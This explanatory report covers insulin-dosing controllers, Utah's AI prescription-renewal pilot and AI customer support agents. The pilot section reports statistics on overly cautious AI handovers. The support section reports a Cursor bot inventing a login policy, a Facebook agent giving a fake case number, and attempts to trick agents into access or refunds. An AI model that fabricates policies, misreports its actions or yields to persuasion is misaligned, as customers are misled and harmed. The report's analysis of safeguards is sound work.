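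A pump has to suspend insulin before glucose is low, because insulin already under the skin keeps working. If glucose is at 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 70 in 15 minutes, so a pump that suspends insulin only at 70 does so too late. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate category for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin. These controllers are easier to trust than full controllers because they can't cause an overdose by adding insulin, though they can still withhold too much.

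When the sensor signal is lost, the system needs a fallback that works while the user is asleep. Insulet's Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without readings, according to a clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy. It then gives no more than a preprogrammed background rate, and returns to full automation when valid readings resume. Pump users relied on such preset rates before automation existed, so doctors know the risks. The system enters and leaves this safe state without human help, unlike the robotaxis in San Francisco, which had to wait for remote staff.

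Some faults need a person to fix them. The software cannot refill an empty pump or replace a blocked tube, so it has to sound an alarm, and the user needs a backup such as an insulin pen.

The system also has to record the command for every dose and the pump's confirmation. If the controller orders half a unit and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the system cannot determine how much insulin is active. Assuming that the pump delivered the dose is safer than giving it again.

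### How the FDA lets manufacturers combine parts

The FDA regulates these controllers as medical devices, and its test for advisory software is irrelevant because they act. In December 2019 it authorised Control-IQ as the first "interoperable automated glycemic controller", a controller that can work with separately cleared sensors and pumps. It also created special controls, requirements specific to this type of device. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets them out:

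- clinical data from the people who will use the device, and a study showing that they can operate it safely
- performance specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to it
- secure pairing, and sharing of information such as battery level and remaining insulin
- safe treatment when a connection fails and when it returns, with test results to prove it
- safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified range
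- a stored record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections

The FDA's rule sets no maximum dose. The manufacturer has to list the hazards, show that it controls each one, and test those controls in the final design. This is sensible because the safe dose of insulin varies so much between people, but it leaves FDA reviewers to judge whether a manufacturer's limit is strict enough.

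The controller may take readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared under separate rules for each, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The sensor manufacturer shows that its readings are accurate enough, the pump manufacturer shows that its pump carries out commands reliably, and the controller manufacturer can rely on this evidence. Later controllers can use a shorter review if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), dated 3 February, clears Medtronic's program for suspending insulin before a predicted glucose low as separate software that works through a compatible pump.

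Users still cannot combine parts freely. The label must list the compatible devices and describe the permitted configurations. The manufacturers must also agree in advance who investigates complaints and reports injuries, which makes it harder for three companies to blame one another.

Components that work separately can fail when connected. In August 2025, Tandem began a recall because a defect in its pump software could trigger an unexpected correction dose when users paired the pump with Dexcom's G7 sensor, according to *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025). The recall affected 122,958 units, according to PlainRecalls (2025). Because of the risk of such failures, the special controls require tests of the connections between components, and a manufacturer has to repeat these tests for each new sensor.

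### What the trials found

The main trial of Control-IQ ran for six months at seven US university centres. Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 112 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. Participants were 14 to 71 years old, and all completed the trial.

| | Closed loop | Pump and sensor |
|---|---|---|
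| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, before | 61% | 59% |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, during the trial | 71% | 59% |
| Same, from midnight to 6 am | 76% | 59% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, during the trial | 1.6% | 2.25% |
| Severe episodes of low glucose | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 1 | 0 |

After adjustment, the closed-loop group spent 11 percentage points more time in the target range, or 2.6 hours a day. It also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, so the gain did not come from giving more insulin and accepting more low blood sugar.

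The sensor that measured this result also supplied the controller's glucose readings. If it had read too high or too low, both the dosing and the measured result would have been wrong in the same direction. The trial therefore needed an independent check, and used HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over two to three months. HbA1c improved by 0.33 percentage points more in the closed-loop group.

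The comparison slightly favoured the new system, because the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin before a predicted episode of low blood sugar. Most participants had used a pump or sensor before, so they may have been better at handling one than the average patient.

In March 2019, during the trial, a software error was found that could stop insulin delivery for several hours or cause a wrong dose when it restarted. The researchers switched off the automation for 33 patients, typically for two weeks, until an update was ready. These patients kept using their pumps, and no serious harm resulted.

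Later studies mostly found similar results. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 analysis of seven randomised trials, found 11.75 percentage points more time in range, but no significant reduction in daytime lows. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a trial of Medtronic systems at 32 centres, found that among people whose HbA1c had been above 8%, it fell by 0.7 points more with automated delivery than with injections. Some people in the injection group had no continuous sensor, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

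*Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* uses data on everyday care from the Swedish national diabetes register from 2014 to 2024. It reports that adults with automated systems had an HbA1c 4.0 millimoles per mole (about 0.37 percentage points) lower than those using injections and a sensor. Conventional pumps with a sensor accounted for 1.7 millimoles per mole of that difference, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points for the automation. The analysis adjusted for age, smoking and other factors, but patients who choose an automated system may still differ from those who don't.

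### Recalls outside the dosing algorithm

No episodes of severe low blood sugar occurred in the 56 patient-years of closed-loop use in the main trial. A trial of this size cannot exclude a rate of about five such episodes per 100 patient-years, and it is even less likely to reveal rare faults in the surrounding equipment.

Tandem released version 2.7 of its iPhone app on 12 February 2024. The app displays information from the company's insulin pump and has limited control over it. The new version could crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart caused more Bluetooth traffic, which could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) lists 85,863 devices and 224 injuries by mid-April, with no deaths. The first fix did not fully work, and Tandem released another on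 20 August.

That is about one injury for every 380 devices. At the same rate, a trial with 112 users would have had a three-in-four chance of having no injuries. The pump could stop even if the dosing algorithm were perfect, so the manufacturer has to test every connected part after an update, including parts that don't deliver insulin. A limit on how often the app may contact the pump, like the message limit on a trading algorithm, could have contained the fault.

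Some safety functions have themselves caused harm. In 2025, the software in Tandem's smaller pump, the Mobi, could wrongly detect a fault in the motor that vibrates for alerts. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the sensor. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) reports four serious injuries. Continuing at the preset rate would probably have been safer, because the Mobi could still sound an alarm. There is more reason to stop a pump that cannot warn its user at all.

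A larger recall of the Mobi followed in November 2026. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some pumps raise false alarms about blocked tubes and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. Suspending insulin makes sense when the tube is blocked, since none can get through, but after a false alarm it leaves a sleeping user without insulin. Unlike the fallback for a lost sensor signal, this suspension lasts until a person ends it, so the manufacturer has to treat false alarms as a hazard.

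Other manufacturers have had recalls. Some of Insulet's pods leaked insulin in 2026, and Webull reported 24 serious injuries by 20 May. A leak may not set off a warning, even in automated mode. The controller may also count the leaked insulin as active and hold back the next dose.

The dosing software can also be faulty. In February 2025 Tandem found that a new version of Control-IQ could misread glucose trends around gaps in the sensor data and give too much or too little insulin. The defect affected the Mobi and Tandem's larger pump, the t:slim X2. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 units of the Mobi. Tandem phoned users and told them to turn off the automation and continue with their preset doses. A good fallback therefore also lets a manufacturer withdraw faulty software without stopping treatment.

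### Why other treatments are harder to automate

Insulin dosing has one measured quantity with an agreed target range. A wrong dose usually shows up within hours, and a preset rate can take over if the automation fails. Few other clinical tasks have all of these features:

| Task | What shows whether the decision was right | How soon | Fallback that needs no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | Glucose | Within hours | Preset rate |
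| Dosing warfarin, a blood thinner | A clotting test | After days | Previous dose, for a limited time |
| Antibiotics for suspected sepsis | No single measurement | Hours to days | None |
| Choosing an antidepressant | Mainly the patient's own account | After weeks | Current dose, for a limited time |
| Chemotherapy | Scans and blood tests | Weeks to months | None |

Warfarin dosing comes closest to insulin dosing, but if software raises the daily warfarin dose too far, the patient may take several more tablets before a test shows the error, and could bleed in the meantime. The software could still make small changes by itself if it had to wait for a new test result before each one. For suspected sepsis, waiting is dangerous, and neither giving antibiotics nor withholding them is a safe default.

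## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can decide when to renew prescriptions, at first with a physician checking each decision. If software renews blood pressure tablets that a patient should no longer take, weeks or months may pass before anyone notices, whereas an insulin controller gets a new glucose reading five minutes after each dose. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians. Deseret News (2026) reported that the service had gone live the month before.

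### What Utah waived

The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator waives particular rules for a named company, for a limited time and under supervision. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. The office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the division that licenses Utah's doctors.

The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the licensing division promises not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The division makes a similar promise to physicians whose names appear on the renewals, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue, and federal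 law still applies.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. The office has since removed two of them, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The list has no controlled substances, injectables or short courses of antibiotics. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

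### From request to pharmacy

A renewal takes five steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network with pharmacies' dispensing records, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician gets the case.
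4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or hands the case to a physician.

The AI system must also hand over the case when the answers conflict, when it is too complex, or when the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

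The photograph and the pharmacy data confirm the drug and the dose, but most of the other information depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's Medical Licensing Board, raised this problem at a meeting in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

A handover is safe only if a physician responds before the tablets run out. If none does, a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, provided that the patient is taking the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill can cover 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed, which gives the patient time to reach a doctor.

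### How the AI gains authority in stages

Under a staged release of authority, a system has to perform well under close supervision before it may act with less. The 2025 agreement has three phases:

| Phase | What physicians review | Degree of authority | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Action after approval | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every decision, afterwards | Action without review | Next 1,000 patients |
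| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Action without review | Rest of the pilot |

The move from phase one to phase two is the important step because a wrong renewal can then reach a pharmacy without a physician having seen it. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before that move, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the conditions. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

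The state's second renewal pilot, with Legion Health, does have pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 cases and over 99% in the next 1,000. Setting these marks in advance is better because nobody can lower them after seeing the results.

Reviewing decisions afterwards makes more sense for renewals than for insulin. A patient who renews early still has tablets left, so a physician who finds a mistake the next day can often cancel the renewal before it does harm. But the agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. It requires the company to review every case in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the figure as 10%.

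In phase three, sampling will reveal the AI's common mistakes but miss most rare ones. If one renewal in a month is dangerous and physicians review 5% of them, they have a 1 in 20 chance of seeing it. If they miss it, the state would depend on pharmacists and patients to notice.

Doctronic also plans regular updates to its system, and the agreement does not require an updated version to return to phase one. A new version could therefore operate with the authority granted to an earlier one, even if physicians never checked the new version in advance.

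The company reports to the office every month on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but it has no deadline. The office's newer pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams, requires any severe adverse event to be reported to regulators within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance.

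Either side can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company breaks its obligations and has no adequate plan to correct the breach, the agreement is void and the licensing division can enforce its rules again. The 2025 text has no insurance clause, but the office now says every participant must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure itself, before it enrols a patient.

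The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ended in October 2026, and an extension is not automatic. As of early December, the state did not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two.

### The results of the first five months

The state published results in May. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and the last column converts them into cases.

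| Outcome | Share | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 72 |
| – the first physician agreed | 91% of these | 66 |
| – only a second physician agreed | about 6% of these | 4 |
| – neither physician agreed | about 3% of these | 2 |
| AI handed the case over | 28% of requests | 28 |
| – the physician agreed with the handover | 69% of these | 19 |
| – the physician found it overly cautious | 31% of these | 9 |

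Press accounts give agreement rates of both 91% and 97%. The 91% figure is the share of recommended renewals that the first physician approved. In the other cases, that physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the file. The 97% figure is the share that at least one of the two physicians approved.

The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had objected to, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. The 91% is therefore the better guide to whether the AI is ready to act alone. If both pilots measure agreement the same way, neither figure would have met Legion's 98% pass mark.

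The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages are not enough to establish this. Two physicians would have to judge the same randomly selected cases without seeing each other's answers.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on blood thinners about recent falls, a physician reading the file would not know that the patient had hit their head. Doctronic could test for such gaps by having a physician interview some patients again from the beginning.

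Those physicians worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in high agreement. The state has begun an independent review of the data but does not appear to have published its findings.

About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated none of its physicians' disagreements with the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published risk scale. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

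Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more cases. If it eliminated all the overly cautious handovers, the AI would renew 81 of every 100 prescriptions instead of 72. Physicians would get a third fewer handovers, but the results above would no longer describe the system in use. The office told TechTarget's readers in its data sheet that it is not rushing to make the system less cautious.

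### What a small sample can rule out

As with Waymo's software fix for work zones, *n* renewals without serious harm do not prove that the true rate of serious harm, *p*, is zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on *p*, a method called the rule of three.

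Reports of the Utah results describe the sample as small without giving the number of cases, so the bound for the actual sample is unknown. The thresholds in the agreement give an idea of what each phase could show, counting one renewal per patient:

| Renewals without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Possible harms per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
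| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could therefore still be one patient in 83. It is probably much lower, since most of the drugs are fairly safe and the patients already take them, but that conclusion comes from general medical knowledge, not from the pilot.

In phase one, the record also measures the combined performance of the AI and the physician. To assess the AI alone, the state has to count the recommendations that would have done serious harm if nobody had checked them. Of 250 requests, the AI would recommend about 180 for renewal. If none of those were dangerous, the upper bound on the AI's rate of dangerous recommendations would be 3/180, or 1.7%, assuming the reviewers missed none.

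The sample also covers many different drugs. If 5 of the 250 renewals were for the blood thinner apixaban and all went well, the harm rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from solving (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, because the rule of three is too rough for so few renewals.) The office's decision to count each medication group separately is therefore an improvement. But the drug list puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the groups follow those classes, a long run of aspirin renewals could qualify the AI to renew apixaban unsupervised.

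### The harm from lapsed prescriptions

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that link patients not taking their medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Someone whose prescription runs out may wait weeks for an appointment, while the AI can process an eligible request in minutes.

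Those estimates include people who forget their tablets, dislike the side effects or cannot afford the medication, and faster renewals would help few of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but he counts cost as part of that friction.

An example with invented numbers shows how safe the AI would have to be. Of 10,000 patients who use the service, 500 would otherwise have run out of their medicine, and 1 in 200 of those 500 would have been seriously harmed as a result. The service therefore prevents 2.5 serious harms, and it does more good than harm if the AI's mistakes seriously harm fewer than 0.025% of patients. By the rule of three, showing this would take 12,000 renewals in which the AI caused no serious harm.

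If only 100 of the 10,000 would otherwise have run out, because most could have got a renewal from their own doctor in time, the service prevents 0.5 harms and the state needs 60,000 clean renewals. Both figures depend heavily on who uses the service, which the state does not yet know. The office acknowledged in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and planned to measure most of them in later phases. It could start now by asking each patient how many tablets they have left and whether they have a doctor.

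### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and interactions. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for years.

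The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. It also reminded the board that it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. The board held one on 21 May and ratified the letter unanimously. A board working group now meets regularly with the office to discuss pilots. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards.

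The state's answer defends phase one well but does less to address the board's main worry, renewals that no physician assesses. The board described how doctors should handle refills, but many refills get less attention than that. The office's memorandum describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, looking only briefly at each patient's recent results. A fair test would compare the AI with these ordinary renewals as well as with careful ones.

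### Should the AI need the full health record?

A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected metformin, a common diabetes drug. The patient's health record may also show that their kidneys have since begun to fail, which can make metformin dangerous. On 6 May the office set out three options for such records:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A | Obtain the record, or have the patient accept a free telehealth visit, before the AI may renew |
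| B | Recommend both, and note the reason if the patient declines |
| C | Nothing new |

The office recommended option B. It argued that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew drugs without full records, so option A would hold the AI to a higher standard than people. It also worried about access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and may have no record to retrieve. It thought option A would add little safety, because the drug list excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring and a physician reviews each renewal in phase one.

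Some of this reasoning is weak. Under option A, people without a doctor could still use the service after a free telehealth visit, so the rule would delay them more than exclude them. Phase two has no physician's review. The same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant for metformin and liver tests as relevant for statins, both of which are on the list. The office also conceded that a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot is meant for.

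The office's proposals for individual drugs are more convincing. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Current lab results would have to be on file, and the patient would see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. The AI could never renew a short course of prednisone, a steroid, by itself.

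The lab requirement limits the AI before it renews a prescription and doesn't depend on the patient's memory. Extending it to metformin and similar drugs before phase two would address much of the board's concern, and patients renewing only vitamin D would not need to share their medical history.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, assessed the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026). She credited it with safeguards such as the early physician reviews and a ban on using patients' data for other purposes. But she found little evidence from before the launch, no plan for an independent evaluation and no clear accountability for errors. Patients might also miss check-ups, because doctors often see them when a prescription is about to expire.

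The evidence before launch was thin. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study. The study tested decisions about how to treat a new complaint, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

The state has since acted on several of Mello's points. It published results, began the independent review and appointed her to its advisory group. It also examined Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state later told the board that the terms had changed to clarify liability.

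Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI system is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which would help an injured patient collect damages but does not determine who is at fault.

The office emphasises that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and calls the licensing standards for these physicians "untouched". That claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against physicians merely for being the named prescriber. Once the AI sends renewals by itself, the named physician may never have seen the case and would not risk their licence over it. A pharmacist would know whom to call, but the physician would have little reason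 to check the AI's work.

### The FDA and other states

Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The FDA's exemption for software that advises clinicians would not cover a system that sends renewals without a clinician. Utah's office says its pilots do not change the FDA's authority over medical software.

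The FDA's restraint lets Utah gather evidence that no one else has. But the agency has not approved the system and could change its position. Its restraint also means that Doctronic has not had to run anything like the clinical trials behind automated insulin delivery, so the phases of Utah's trial are the main test the system has to pass.

Other states could follow. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), Arizona and Texas had created AI sandboxes by January and Wyoming was preparing one. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks agencies in Arizona, Delaware and Texas may clash as Utah's did, because those states have not settled who oversees AI tools that treat patients.

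So far, most of the expansion has been within Utah. August AI has joined Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions, Nolla's system diagnoses and treats mild acne, and Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. The state has asked the licensing board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. Each new pilot needs physicians to review its early cases, and the state needs staff to audit the reports.

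For the longer term, the state is considering whether to license AI systems somewhat like doctors. The FDA would evaluate their training, the state would monitor them during a "digital residency", and they could be disciplined afterwards. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also argued for licensing AI, so that every system meets a common standard before it treats patients. Unlike a doctor's licence, an AI system's licence would have to apply to a particular version and lapse when the company changes the system substantially.

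## Air Canada, Cursor and support agents that misstate company policy

Utah requires physicians to check an AI system's first prescription renewals, but a company can deploy an AI customer support agent without a regulator's approval. Some of these agents only answer questions about prices and rules, while others can also pay refunds, change bookings or reset passwords. Their failures usually become public when a customer complains. The best-known complaint was against Air Canada, over the price of two flights.

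### The wrong answer on Air Canada's website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, quotes the chatbot's answer, which said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page that contradicted it, stating that the discount did not apply once the trip was over.

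Moffatt bought two tickets for more than 1,600 Canadian dollars in total and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, even after an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt then went to the tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia and decided this one without an oral hearing.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

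The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that it was careless, that the customer reasonably relied on the information, and that they lost money as a result. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

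### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and its decisions do not bind the courts. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development, because companies were already liable for automated tools that follow a fixed program. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been such a tool.

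Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal could not consider them. A company that submitted a clear term, or evidence that it had tested its chatbot carefully, might have won. The ruling was based on Air Canada's carelessness and the loss it caused, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can commit a company to a deal.

### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who wrote to customer support got an e-mail from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that there was no such policy and that Sam was an AI system. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

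Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that caused the logouts. He also wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cursor now labelled AI replies in its support e-mails.

The label lets customers know that software wrote the e-mail, but they still cannot tell whether the policy in it exists. The invented policy also made the bug harder to find, because customers who believed the logouts were deliberate had no reason to report them as a fault.

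### A fake case number and 20,000 Instagram accounts

In April 2026, Daniel Fisk Bennett, a Facebook user in Washington State, spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to change the name on a page. Bennett asked whether the agent was really passing the case to a person. It replied, "I'm actually escalating it", and gave a case number, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. When Bennett challenged this, the agent said that the number was fake and that it had not created a ticket. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to the station.

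The admission is no more reliable than the original claim, because the same model produced both. Only Meta's ticket system could show whether a case existed.

A second failure at Meta did far more damage. In March, Meta announced that its AI support would be able to reset passwords, advertising the feature as "Solutions, not just suggestions". Hackers later claimed to have taken over Instagram accounts just by asking the support chatbot to change the e-mail address, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The claims coincided with takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

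Meta described the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. A person could ask the support tool for a password reset link and give any e-mail address. The system should have rejected addresses that did not belong to the account, but it sent links to them. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that 20,225 people were affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

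Meta maintains that the AI tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. If so, nobody had to manipulate the model, and giving it better instructions would not have helped. But Meta had let the tool start password resets without making sure that the identity check worked. Meta switched the tool off the day the bug was discovered, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the check before relaunching.

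### Five hard requirements for support agents

A wrong answer usually does harm only if a customer acts on it. When the agent can use a company's systems, a wrong decision takes effect at once, and people will try to cause one. Five hard requirements follow from these cases:

| Requirement | What it means in practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers come from an approved text | The agent quotes the current rule, or hands over if it finds none | Air Canada, Cursor |
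| A program outside the model checks permissions | The model can request an action but cannot carry it out by itself | Refunds or discounts that the company never allowed |
| Value caps | Limits per payment, per customer and per day | Repeated small frauds |
| The agent cannot waive identity checks | Reset links go only to addresses already on the account | Instagram |
| The system of record confirms each action | The agent reports a ticket or refund only after the company's database shows it | Facebook |

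A link to the approved text is not enough to meet the first requirement. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct policy but still misstated the rule. It is safer to show customers the exact wording, taken from a single copy that the website and the agent both use.

The agent also has to look up the text even when a customer's message seems to contain the answer. In July 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap mistakenly told a customer by e-mail that a subscription would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. When the customer questioned this, the company's AI agent confirmed it (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*). The correct price was $69.50 for 48 rolls, and checking the price list would have exposed the typo. The company shut the agent down.

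If the agent finds no rule, it should pass the question to a person. If Cursor's agent had done this, users would have waited longer for an answer, but staff would have heard about the bug. Customers in some countries, such as Spain, have a legal right to reach a person.

Permission checks belong outside the model because a language model processes the company's instructions and the customer's messages as parts of the same text. Suppose a customer who paid $90 claims to be the shop's manager and demands a $900 refund. A persuasive message may cause the model to request the refund. A separate program then looks up the order, finds a payment of $90 and blocks the refund. The customer's messages can't influence this program because it doesn't receive them.

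The program must look up these facts itself. If it relies on the model to fill in a field such as "identity confirmed", a customer who deceives the model also gets past the check.

A cap on single payments does not prevent repeated fraud. In a hypothetical example, a shop lets its agent refund up to $50 without review, and fraudsters find a message that always gets them the full amount. If they use it 2,000 times overnight, the shop loses $100,000. A $3,000 daily cap on total refunds would stop them after 60. Honest customers would also have to wait until morning, but pausing refunds is a tolerable safe state.

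Caps on value do not help with password resets, because one wrong reset gives away a whole account. But Meta's system should never have sent a reset link to an unknown address, so an alarm triggered by the first such link could have exposed the fault in April.

A confirmation message works best if the model doesn't write it. The ticket system can insert the case number, so that a number appears only if a ticket exists. If the connection fails and the agent cannot tell whether a refund went through, it should tell the customer and check again before retrying the refund.

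### How τ-bench tests an agent

Companies can test support agents on simulated customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents, introduced a widely used test of this kind, *τ-bench* (2024). It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

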